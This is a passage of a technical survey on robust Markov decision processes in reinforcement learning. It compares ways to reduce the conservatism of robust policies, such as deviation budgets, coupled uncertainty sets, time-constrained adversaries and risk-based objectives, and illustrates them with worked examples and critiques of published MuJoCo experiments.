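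Suppose a robot has to take 20 steps along a narrow ledge. It slips with probability 0.01 at each step, or 0.06 if something disturbs it. If Nature can disturb D of the steps, the worst-case chance of crossing is 0.99^(20−D) × 0.94^D.

| Disturbed steps | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.29 |

Suppose the robot could also take a detour that succeeds with probability 0.6 under all conditions. The robust policy crosses the ledge if D is at most 5 and takes the detour if D is 6 or more. With the full rectangular set, it therefore accepts a success probability that is 0.22 lower under the nominal model to guard against 20 disturbances in a row.

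Whether that is too cautious depends on what causes the disturbances. If they are independent gusts that affect one step in 20, then 20 disturbances in a row will practically never happen. But if the soles of the robot's feet have worn smooth, every step is riskier, and the guarantee for a policy prepared for two disturbances doesn't apply.

For independent deviations, Mannor and colleagues give a formula for choosing D. If m is the expected number of deviations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is at most

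m + ⅓ ln(1/δ) × [ 1 + √(1 + 18m / ln(1/δ)) ]

If each of the 20 steps has a 5% chance of a disturbance, then m = 1. With δ = 0.05 the formula gives 4.6, so the designer would choose D = 4, which gives a worst-case crossing probability of 0.66. This D is slightly higher than necessary, since an exact calculation gives D = 3. Even D = 3 underestimates the robot's average chance of crossing. With random disturbances at this rate, the average chance of a slip is 0.0125 per step, and the robot crosses with probability 0.78.

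To find the best policy, Mannor and colleagues add the number of remaining deviations, d, to the state. For a task with a fixed number of steps, no discounting and known rewards, the value at step t is

v_t(s, d) = max over a of the smaller of

- r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1}(s′, d)
- min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′) v_{t+1}(s′, d − 1) ]

In the first expression Nature keeps the nominal row and saves its deviation for later, while in the second it uses one deviation now. When d = 0, only the first expression applies. An algorithm computes these values backwards from the last step, and the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to D. The best action can depend on d, so a helicopter might avoid an exposed route at first but take it once Nature has no storms left.

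This requires the agent to notice each deviation after it happens. Mannor and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for events such as storms and market crashes. It is much less reasonable for the robot on the ledge, which cannot tell after a safe step whether its chance of slipping was 0.01 or 0.06. The robot doesn't need this information to choose between the ledge and the detour, because it chooses before the first step. But a robot that could turn back halfway would need to know d. Grand-Clément describes the requirement as a significant departure from ordinary robust MDPs, in which the agent sees only states and its own actions.

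Mannor and colleagues also study a version in which Nature chooses before the run which states deviate, again at most D of them, and the agent does not observe the choice. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even if each state's uncertain parameters can vary only along a line segment. The proof reduces the vertex cover problem to this one. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether a given number of points in a network is enough to touch every link. If only the rewards are uncertain, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, provided each state's uncertainty set is simple enough to optimise over.

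The version that dynamic programming can solve may again be the more pessimistic one. Suppose an action leads by chance to one of two states, and D = 1. If Nature has to choose in advance, it may place its deviation in the state the agent never reaches, but if it can choose during the run, it disturbs whichever state the agent reaches.

Counting deviations gives a tiny error the same weight as a large one, which suits rare shocks better than constant small errors. Mannor and colleagues therefore also let Nature make partial deviations. A change that goes halfway to the edge of the uncertainty set uses up half a deviation, and the total still cannot exceed D. Dividing the remaining budget into small units lets an algorithm solve this version approximately.

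The method was tested in a simulation of a shop over 100 days. The shop could hold 20 items and normally had about 10 customers a day, but on rush days 20 arrived at once. Rushes came at random, with three different frequencies tested. When D was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as one designed with knowledge of the rush probability. The nominal policy (D = 0) and the rectangular one (D = 100) both earned less. This is good evidence that an intermediate D can help, but choosing it well required a reasonable idea of how often rushes occur.

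### Sets that Nature reveals as the agent goes

Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalised the limit on deviations to k-rectangular sets, which Grand-Clément's notes also cover. Nature's choice of row for one state may rule out some rows for states the agent has not yet visited. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of unvisited states, Nature's earlier choices can leave at most k different collections of options.

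An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because Nature's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. If Nature can deviate at most D times, k is D + 1, because only the number of deviations left matters, and it ranges from 0 to D. If a robot has one of two possible masses and any row is enough to identify which, k is 3, because Nature's remaining options are "heavy", "light" or, before it has chosen any row, "either".

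Dynamic programming then works on pairs of a state and a collection of remaining options. If k collections are possible, there are at most k times as many states as in the original problem. This is efficient if k is small. With ten possible masses, k is 11 if every row identifies the mass, but it can reach 1,023 if rows rule out only some of the masses, since any nonempty combination might remain. If the mass can take any value in a range, there is no finite k.

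The method also lets Nature see the agent's action before choosing. In a long but finite version of the example with p, Nature would see the first action and choose p to make it fail. It would then have to keep p fixed, so the agent would lose only the first reward. The guaranteed return would be about 3.84, compared with 4.29 for a p fixed in advance and 0 for independent failures.

The theory covers only fixed-length tasks in which the agent visits each state at most once, and it requires the agent to observe the row of transition probabilities that Nature picked, not just the next state. An agent that observes the row learns p from a single transition, but one that sees only next states may need hundreds of transitions to distinguish a probability of 0.90 from one of 0.85.

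### Sets built from shared factors

Another way to couple states is to let a few common causes determine all the transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Process* gives the example of a patient whose genes and general health affect how the disease develops at every stage. In its model, each row of the transition kernel is a fixed mixture of r factors:

P(· | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁ + … + u_r(s, a) w_r

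Each factor w is a probability distribution over next states. The weights u are known, and Nature picks each factor independently from its own set. An error in one factor affects every row that gives it weight. The paper calls these sets r-rectangular, presents them as much less conservative than s-rectangular sets, and shows how to find an optimal policy efficiently.

But Grand-Clément's 2026 notes show that this kind of coupling may not restrict Nature at all. If rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over the factor-based set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it.

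Suppose, for example, that a patient either recovers or does not. Under factor 1 the chance of recovery is between 0.8 and 0.9, and under factor 2 it is between 0.2 and 0.4. One treatment gives the factors weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest chance of recovery is 0.68 with the first treatment and 0.38 with the second, and both occur when the factors are at their lowest values, 0.8 and 0.2. Letting nature choose each row separately therefore does not make the worst case any worse.

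The factor-based sets did look less conservative in the paper's own tests, where their robust policies had better worst-case and nominal returns than those from an s-rectangular set. By Grand-Clément's result, the coupling cannot explain this difference, because the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the factor-based one gives the same optimal policies and worst-case returns. The s-rectangular set probably allowed larger changes to single rows.

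Coupling therefore reduces pessimism only if it forces Nature into a tradeoff. The unknown parameter p does this because any value that makes one action fail makes the other succeed. Limiting the number of deviations also works, since a deviation used now is not available later. Factors can create tradeoffs too if rewards depend on the next state, but evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor.

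### Limiting how fast parameters change

The methods so far need a list of states, but a similar idea works with neural networks. In the time-constrained robust MDP of Zouitine and colleagues, a vector ψ of physical parameters, such as a pendulum's mass and length, determines the whole kernel. The adversary can change ψ during a run, but by no more than L at each step:

‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L

With L = 0 the parameters stay constant, and with a very large L the adversary can make them jump to any value in the permitted range. Values of L in between suit gradual changes, such as wear in a joint or traffic building up on a road.

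The worst case now depends on the current parameters as well as the state, because they determine what the adversary can reach next. Zouitine and colleagues therefore include ψ in the state and let the adversary pick the change b. With x(a) as the probability of taking action a, the robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s, ψ) = max over x of min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of Σ x(a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P_{ψ+b}(s′ | s, a) v(s′, ψ + b) ]

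They prove that repeated updates with this equation converge. However, the resulting policy needs to know ψ, and a real robot usually cannot measure its own friction or payload directly. They therefore test three variants:

- Oracle-TC gives the policy the true parameters.
- Stacked-TC gives it the previous state and action along with the current state. A heavy robot accelerates less after the same command, so one transition contains some information about ψ.
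- The plain version, TC, gives it only the current state.

The convergence proof covers only the oracle variant. If ψ is hidden, the best policy may need memory, and Zouitine and colleagues prove only a limit on how fast the worst-case return can change. If each row of the kernel changes by at most L_P per step in L1 distance and the rewards stay the same, the worst-case return changes by at most γL_P/(1 − γ)² per step. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 9,900 L_P. Even if L_P is only 0.0001, the bound allows a change of 99 within 100 steps. Returns cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound barely restricts the worst-case return over a whole episode.

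Limiting how fast the adversary can change the parameters matters only because the states share them. With an sa-rectangular set, one fixed transition kernel can be the worst case for the whole run, so an adversary that starts with that kernel gains nothing by changing it. When states share parameters, an adversary without the limit can do more harm by making the robot heavy in one state and light in the next, and the limit prevents this.

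### Results on five simulated robots

Zouitine and colleagues tested the method on five MuJoCo tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker. Each task had three uncertain parameters, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They added the speed limit to RARL and to M2TD3, the method that searches for the worst simulator settings. They compared these versions with unmodified RARL and M2TD3, as well as with domain randomisation and ordinary TD3. They trained every method for five million steps with each of ten random seeds.

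In training, L was 0.001, so a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. If a torso's mass can vary by 4 kg, for example, it changes by at most 4 grams per step.

For the main test, the researchers froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it for another five million steps, with the same limit of 0.001. For the static tests, they held the parameters constant at each of 1,000 grid points and recorded the average and the lowest return. They rescaled each task's scores so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. The table shows means over the five tasks.

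| Method | Slow attack | Static average | Static worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | −0.08 | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| TC-RARL | 1.46 | 1.53 | 0.92 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 | 2.91 | 1.02 |
| Stacked-TC-M2TD3 | 2.10 | 2.23 | 0.58 |
| M2TD3, parameters visible | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| Oracle-TC-M2TD3 | 3.07 | 3.12 | 0.39 |

Among the policies that see only the current state, TC-M2TD3 did best in every column. The speed limit gave it a large lead over M2TD3 under the slow attack and in the static average. In the static worst case its lead was only 0.02, much smaller than the spreads between seeds (0.68 for TC-M2TD3 and 1.01 for M2TD3), so the speed limit left the overall worst case about the same.

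On Ant, TC-M2TD3's worst-case score was −0.06, no better than ordinary TD3, so it lost all the protection that M2TD3 provides there. On the other four tasks, it scored between 1.19 and 1.49. A designer who cares mainly about the worst case could reasonably prefer M2TD3 for Ant.

The averages also depend on how the researchers scaled the scores. Dividing by the gap between TD3 and M2TD3 inflates scores wherever that gap is small, which probably explains values as high as 7.79 on Hopper. Humanoid also has a large effect because its results varied widely. Under the slow attack, TC-M2TD3 scored 4.02 on Humanoid and Stacked-TC-M2TD3 scored −1.42. Without this task, the stacked version would have the higher average, 2.98 compared with 2.62. The table is therefore weak evidence that extra information about the last transition makes a policy worse.

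TC-M2TD3's advantage over domain randomisation is more consistent. Under the slow attack, it scored higher on every task except Ant, where the two were about equal. Its clearest leads were on HalfCheetah (2.42 against 1.59) and Hopper (5.16 against 2.28), where the spreads were small compared with the difference in scores.

The main test favoured the time-constrained methods, because they had trained against adversaries with the same speed limit. The static tests are fairer in this respect, and TC-M2TD3 did well in those too. Zouitine and colleagues also ran a test in which the parameters moved at random by up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the training limit, and the time-constrained policies again outperformed the others. But random movement is much milder than a deliberate attack at that speed, so the test doesn't show how well the policies would perform against a fast adversary.

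The results also don't prove that less pessimism caused the whole improvement. Domain randomisation trains for roughly the static average, so its exact solution would match or beat the average of any other policy with the same inputs. But TC-M2TD3 scored 2.91 on that average and domain randomisation only 1.68, so domain randomisation fell well short of its own optimum. Some of the gaps in the table must therefore come from differences in how well each method trains. A slow adversary may be easier to learn from, like the restrained adversaries described earlier.

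TC-RARL's scores, by contrast, were close to those of domain randomisation in the first two columns. This may be because parameters barely move within an episode when L is 0.001. If each training episode starts from random parameters, the protagonist trains under conditions similar to domain randomisation with a slight drift.

Attacks on actions and observations can also be limited in how fast they change. Zouitine and colleagues describe GRAD (Liang and colleagues, 2023), which trains a policy against a population of adversaries whose disturbances cannot change abruptly from one step to the next. GRAD builds on the PR-MDP, in which an adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action, and GRAD's disturbances stay close to a nominal kernel. The time-constrained robust MDP instead lets the parameters drift across the whole uncertainty set, given enough time.

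The designer still has to choose L, and neither the equation nor the MuJoCo tests give a value for a real machine. One way is to set it from measured data, as Marquis and colleagues did with flight data in their 2025 aircraft study. They did not also train against an adversary without a speed limit, so the study does not show how much caution the limit removed.

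## Methods that reduce conservatism

A designer who finds a robust policy too cautious can change the uncertainty set, the objective, the adversary, or how they select and run the policy. Some of these changes remove unnecessary protection, as coupled uncertainty sets do by excluding combinations that cannot occur. Others make the policy perform worse under some disturbances so that it performs better elsewhere.

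### Sets that protect the chosen policy

A confidence region that contains the true transition probabilities is sufficient to guarantee a return, but not necessary. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one action and three possible outcomes, two with a reward of 0.25 and one with a reward of −1. The average probabilities estimated from the data are 10/21, 10/21 and 1/21, which give an expected reward of 0.19. To guarantee a reward with 80% confidence, the usual method draws an L1 ball around these averages that contains the true probabilities with 80% confidence. The ball has a radius of 0.277, and the worst distribution in it gives an expected reward of only 0.025.

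The expected reward depends only on the probability of the third outcome, because the other two both pay 0.25. Most of the uncertainty is about how probability divides between those two. With 80% confidence, the third outcome's probability is below 0.077, so the expected reward is at least 0.153. Lobo and colleagues report 0.17, slightly more than their stated distribution implies. The ball's lower bound of 0.025 holds with about 98% confidence, far more than the designer asked for.

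Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the general condition. Let v be the worst-case values that the robust method computes for its chosen policy, and let p be the true row for state s and the policy's action a. These values are a valid lower bound on the true ones if, in every state,

min over q in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ q(s′) v(s′) ≤ Σ p(s′) v(s′)

A set meets this condition if it contains p or another row at least as bad for v. One update with the true probabilities then leaves every value in v the same or higher. Further updates never lower the values, and they converge to the true ones, so no value in v is too high.

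A confidence region protects every policy and every value function at once, although the designer will use only one policy. The difficulty is that the chosen policy's values depend on the set, while the best set depends on those values. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, deals with this by repetition:

1. Guess a value function.
2. For each state–action pair, build a small set that is safe for all the value functions collected so far.
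3. Solve the robust MDP with these sets.
4. If the sets are not safe for the resulting value function, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

RSVF uses a posterior, a probability distribution over transition kernels that combines the data with the designer's prior beliefs. The algorithm draws many rows from the posterior and finds a safe level, one that the true expected value reaches with high probability. It still divides the permitted error among all state–action pairs, as a standard confidence region does. A badly chosen prior can make the guarantee false.

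Petrik and Russell also show how much larger the standard region is because it covers every value function. If the designer knows how the states rank by value, the factor 2^S in the usual radius falls to S. Then only errors in the total probability of the best state, the best two states and so on matter, and there are S such groups. With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 visits per state-action pair and 95% confidence, the L1 radius drops from 0.40 to 0.16.

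Lobo and colleagues avoid building a set at all. They replace the minimum in the robust Bellman equation with the value at risk, VaR_α, the highest level that an uncertain quantity reaches with probability at least 1 − α:

v(s) = max over a of VaR_α [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ], with p drawn from the posterior

This update is still a contraction, so value iteration converges, and the algorithm can estimate the update from posterior samples. The reduction in conservatism grows with the number of possible next states. With plenty of data, the posterior is roughly normal, and a region that contains the true row of transition probabilities with 95% probability must extend 4.1 standard deviations in every direction with 10 next states, and 11.1 with 100. Protecting the expected value of a single value function takes 1.64 standard deviations in either case.

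### Choosing the shape with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past data, without a prior, to scale a set so that it contains a new outcome with a chosen probability. Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. The usual method fixes the set's shape in advance, for example as a ball or a box. Chen and colleagues (2026) instead learn a polyhedron whose faces exclude the outcomes that would hurt the decision most.

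Learning the shape and the scale from the same data would make the set too small, because the shape would fit chance patterns in those data. Chen and colleagues therefore learn the shape first, then rescale it on fresh data. In their experiments, the rescaled sets contained close to the intended 90% of outcomes, while sets without this step sometimes contained too few. Among the methods that met the target, theirs had the lowest or nearly the lowest worst-case cost.

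Some competing uncertainty sets had a smaller volume but led to more expensive decisions. Reducing volume can shrink a set in directions that hardly affect the decision without shrinking it in those that make the decision expensive. Unlike RSVF, the method keeps full coverage of the outcome and reduces pessimism only through the choice of the set's shape.

The extra steps use data and computation. The fresh data used to rescale the uncertainty set cannot also be used to learn its shape, and if there is too little of it, coverage becomes unreliable. An exact solver proved its answer optimal within 30 minutes in 50 of 80 runs on a task with real energy data, but in only 3 of 20 runs on another task. The researchers used an approximate method for the remaining runs. They studied only one-step decisions. In an MDP, the policy influences which states the agent sees, so exchangeability is harder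 to justify.

An uncertainty set can also change while the agent acts. Ou and Bi describe a method by Lim and colleagues (2013), which assumes that only some state–action pairs behave adversarially and that the agent doesn't know which. The agent treats each pair as an ordinary random one until the pair's transitions fail a statistical test, then plans for that pair's worst case. This makes the agent less cautious where the model fits, but it must experience some disturbances before it can prepare for them.

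### Objectives other than the worst case

The designer can instead keep the set and change how a policy's returns across it combine into one score. Four common alternatives are:

- Soft-robust: maximise the average return over a chosen distribution of kernels, as in domain randomisation.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): maximise the average of R(π, P) over the worst α share of that distribution.
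- Percentile: maximise the level y that R(π, P) reaches with probability at least 1 − α.
- Robust satisficing: fix a target τ and choose the policy with the smallest k ≥ 0 such that R(π, P) ≥ τ − k × (distance of P from P̂) for every P.

Suppose that four policies earn the following returns under four models.

| | Nominal | Mild change | Moderate change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
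| Distance from nominal | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Policy A | 100 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Policy B | 90 | 85 | 80 | −60 |
| Policy C | 85 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Policy D | 62 | 60 | 58 | 50 |

With α = 0.2 for both CVaR and the percentile, the scores are:

| Policy | Nominal | Average | Percentile | CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 71.5 | 80 | 10 | −60 |
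| C | 85 | 76 | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| D | 62 | 59.4 | 58 | 54 | 50 |

D is best under the worst-case objective, with a price of robustness of 38. C is best under both the average and CVaR objectives. It lowers the price of robustness to 15, but its worst-case return is 10 lower than D's. B is best under the percentile objective because that objective doesn't measure how bad the worst 20% of cases are. B would score the same if its return under the severe change were −6,000.

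CVaR is itself a kind of worst case, the lowest average that Nature can produce by reweighting the models if no model's probability can rise to more than 1/α times its original value. With α = 0.2, Nature can raise the severe change from 0.1 to 0.5 and put the remaining 0.5 on the moderate one, which gives C its score of 55. At α = 0.1 CVaR is the same as the worst case here, and at α = 1 it is the plain average, so changing α moves the policy gradually between the two. Lobo and colleagues point out that much of the reinforcement learning literature applies CVaR to chance events under a known model, which does not protect against errors in the model.

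All three objectives need believable probabilities for the models. They are also harder to optimise than a rectangular worst case, because the unknown kernel stays the same for the whole run and the agent cannot treat each state separately. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor proved that optimising the percentile objective is NP-hard in general. They also showed that a simpler objective gives nearly the same result once there are enough observations. The VaR update of Lobo and colleagues optimises a lower bound on the percentile objective.

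Robust satisficing requires a distance and a target but no probabilities. In the example, it selects A for a target of 90, C for a target of 80 and D for a target of 60. At a target of 80, C has the smallest k, 100, because it falls 40 short at a distance of 0.4. A needs a k of 250 and B needs 350. D does not qualify because it misses the target even under the nominal model. The guarantee covers every kernel but weakens with distance from the nominal model, so it may be very weak under severe changes. Ou and Bi report that Ruan and colleagues (2023) applied this objective to MDPs and developed an efficient algorithm for it.

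Safe policy improvement chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the one already in use, where the worst case is taken over all kernels in the set. Models in which every policy does badly have little influence, because the old policy does badly there too. But the method can favour the old policy too strongly. Each policy in the table does worse than each of the others under at least one model, so the method would keep whichever one was already in use. Ou and Bi add that the problem is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets.

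### Attacks that preserve part of the reward

In their work on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues limit the adversary by how much it damages the task. CoDRA instead weighs the harm against the size of the disturbance. For each state and action, let Q_nominal be the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable value under the strongest attack in the set. An attack is permitted only if some policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

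Q_worst + α (Q_nominal − Q_worst)

With a nominal value of 100, a worst-case value of 20 and α = 0.6, an attack must leave a value of at least 68 achievable. The adversary can use the whole uncertainty set at α = 0 and can do no harm at α = 1. A strong attack may therefore be allowed on open ground but not on the narrow bridge described earlier.

For a single choice, this objective is a weighted average of nominal and worst-case returns. In the earlier delivery example with ε = 0.05, the bridge returns 7.8 under the nominal model and 2.3 in the worst case, while the detour returns 5 and 4.25. At α = 0.6, the bridge scores 5.6 and the detour 4.7, so the robot crosses the bridge. At α = 0.3, the bridge scores 3.95 and the detour 4.475, so the robot takes the detour. The choice changes at α ≈ 0.41.

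This also prevents the failure that occurs when the adversary can ruin every action equally. If Q_worst is the same everywhere, the permitted attacks shrink all differences in value between actions by the factor α but keep the actions in the same order, so the best nominal policy remains optimal. The agent can still learn to recover from disturbances, but it doesn't prefer a safer route to a riskier one with a higher nominal return. The method therefore favours safer routes only if the uncertainty set is reasonable.

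With neural networks, nobody can compute the best policy against every attack, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the protagonist. They train one critic to estimate the copy's return after an attack of any given size. A second critic estimates the returns without an attack and under constant full-strength attacks, and these two estimates set a threshold. In each state, the method tries 40 attack sizes and finds the largest for which the first critic's estimate stays above the threshold. An existing method supplies the direction of the attack.

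Most attacks are much weaker than this limit. Their size is drawn from an exponential distribution with 99% of its probability below the limit, so the average attack is about a fifth of the limit. The other 1% of attacks exceed the limit, so the protagonist also faces some very hard cases.

### The HalfCheetah experiments

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with attacks on observations only. They trained an ordinary SAC policy for 20 million steps, then trained it against attacks for another 30 million. They used three random seeds for each setting. The main attack used SAC's critic to find the change in the observation that would most reduce the estimated return.

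In an initial test on a policy that did not learn, lower values of α led to larger attacks and lower returns, as intended. In the full training runs, values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across the whole range of test attacks, and α = 0.6 did best.

Policies trained at one constant attack size did well at that size but poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Training with sizes drawn uniformly at random made policies robust to a wider range of sizes. In the main test, the policy trained with α = 0.6 did better than both at every attack size and without an attack. In tests with two other attacks, policies trained for a particular size sometimes did slightly better than the α = 0.6 policy at that size, but they did worse without an attack or under stronger ones.

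The results support varying the attack strength, but they are weaker evidence that the learned critic is necessary. The reward-preserving method used mostly small attacks and a few large ones, while the random baseline used all sizes equally often. A baseline with the same mixture of sizes, chosen without regard to the state, would help show whether the improvement comes from the critic's choices or from the mixture itself. The tests also did not include stronger, learned attackers such as PA-AD, and the researchers selected α = 0.6 using the same kinds of attack as in the comparison.

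### A single adaptive coefficient

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, use a simpler adjustment. Their method, A2P, blends the protagonist's action a with the adversary's action b, as in the NR-MDP, but changes the adversary's weight ε during training. It measures the distance d between the two actions and keeps a running average of d. The weight then changes by

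c × sign(average − d) × σ(|average − d|)

where c is a step size and σ is a fixed function. A2P needs no extra critics and no access to the simulator's physical parameters. But the distance between two actions says little about how dangerous a state is, since a small change of action can matter more at the edge of a bridge than a large one on open ground.

The formula also does not match Liu and colleagues' explanation. They write that the attack should weaken when the adversary's action is close to the protagonist's, but the formula increases ε when the two actions are closer than average.

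The A2P experiments used four MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, and changed mass and friction together in 121 combinations per task. A2P did better overall than both ordinary SAC and a version with a fixed ε. During training, A2P's returns stayed close to SAC's, while the fixed-ε version's were lower. A2P was also more robust than a version that drew ε at random.

An experiment in the A2P paper casts doubt on the explanation for the method's success. The parameter β sets how slowly the running average changes. On Hopper, the best setting, β = 0.5, scored 3,043 without an attack and 2,621 under an attack on observations. With β = 1, the running average stays at its starting value of zero, so by the formula ε can only fall and the adversary gradually disappears. That policy scored nearly as well, at 2,972 and 2,566, and the differences are well within the variation between runs. Nobody has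 compared A2P directly with reward-preserving attacks, and the main tests of the two methods used different disturbances.

### Best-effort policies

Sometimes several policies have the same worst-case return but differ under every milder model. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, propose a rule for choosing among them. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. They look for a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and prove that one always exists for s-rectangular sets.

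In one example, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and a second does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and every policy earns nothing, so both actions have the same robust value. For every other ξ, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always taking the second action returns 6.21, compared with 4.50 for always taking the first.

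The algorithm starts with all policies that are optimal in the worst case and keeps those with the highest best-case return. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values change as the kernel moves between its worst and best cases.

Abate and colleagues tested this on grids in which a robot may slip. For each direction, the robot had one action with a fixed chance of slipping and another whose chance could be lower but not higher. PRISM, a standard tool for analysing MDPs, treated these actions as equally good. It chose the better one in between 21% and 90% of states, depending mainly on the order in which the actions were listed. The added step raised this to 100%. It roughly doubled the running time on small grids, from about 2 to 4 seconds, but added only about 11% on a grid of 10,000 states.

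This remedy keeps the full worst-case return, but it helps only when policies tie exactly in the worst case. In the table of four policies, D is the only worst-case optimum, so the rule would still choose D over C. The rule can also break ties in a risky way. If Nature can make the bridge, the detour and waiting all fail equally badly, none of the three dominates another, and the algorithm picks the bridge because its best case is highest. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case.

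### Adding robustness after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* leaves training unchanged and adds caution while the agent is running. Before each action, the agent simulates several plans in a learned model of the environment. After each simulated step, the method shifts the predicted state, within a radius r, in the direction that most reduces its value as estimated by a learned value function. The agent then takes the first action of the plan that does best under these shifts and plans again at the next step.

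A designer can therefore change r without retraining, but the value function comes from ordinary training and does not account for future disturbances. Planning with one simulated step is equivalent to applying one robust Bellman update to nominal values. Longer plans do not have this interpretation, and the method has no formal guarantee.

Pessimistic planning can also lead the agent into situations missing from the model's training data. The method therefore trains several models and stops a simulation when their predictions differ by more than a threshold. Without this check, the planner did worse than the original policy on Reacher, a task with a simulated robot arm.

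The researchers tested the planner on Reacher and Hopper with five seeds each. They changed the damping and gear ratio on Reacher, and the torso mass and friction on Hopper. The planner reduced the performance loss in all cases. Planning without the pessimistic shifts still gave a significant part of the improvement on Reacher, but in other tests the shifts often accounted for all of it.

Planning each action on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics processor. That allows at most about 11 actions a second, which is slow for a robot that has to keep its balance. These timings used plans of 20 steps, while the listed setting for Hopper is 40. On Reacher, where 5 steps were enough, each action took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds.

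### What the remedies require

No study has compared all these remedies on the same task, so the table cannot rank them by performance.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Required knowledge | Computation | New choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets adapted to the policy | lower bound on return with chosen confidence | data and a sound prior | repeated robust solutions or posterior sampling | prior, confidence level |
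| Decision-aware conformal sets | coverage of the outcome in one-step decisions | exchangeable data | costly to solve exactly | number of faces, data split |
| Average, CVaR or percentile | depends on the probabilities of the models | distribution over models | harder than a rectangular worst case | distribution, and α for CVaR and percentile |
| Robust satisficing | shortfall limited in proportion to distance | nominal model and a distance | efficient algorithm available | target |
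| Reward-preserving attacks | none with neural networks | a set of possible attacks | two extra critics | α, two attack limits |
| A2P | none for robustness to changed physics | no physical parameters | little beyond adversarial training | starting weight, step size, β |
| Best-effort policies | same worst-case return as before | an s-rectangular set | less than double in tests | none |
| Post-hoc planning | none | learned model and value function | planning before every action | radius, threshold, plan length |

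The new parameters also differ in how easy they are to choose. A satisficing target can come from the task itself, such as the lowest speed at which a delivery robot is still useful. The level α in CVaR expresses how much risk the designer accepts. By contrast, Schott and colleagues found their value of α by testing many settings under attack, and the post-hoc method's settings also came from repeated trials. Both choices still depend on having test disturbances that resemble the real ones.
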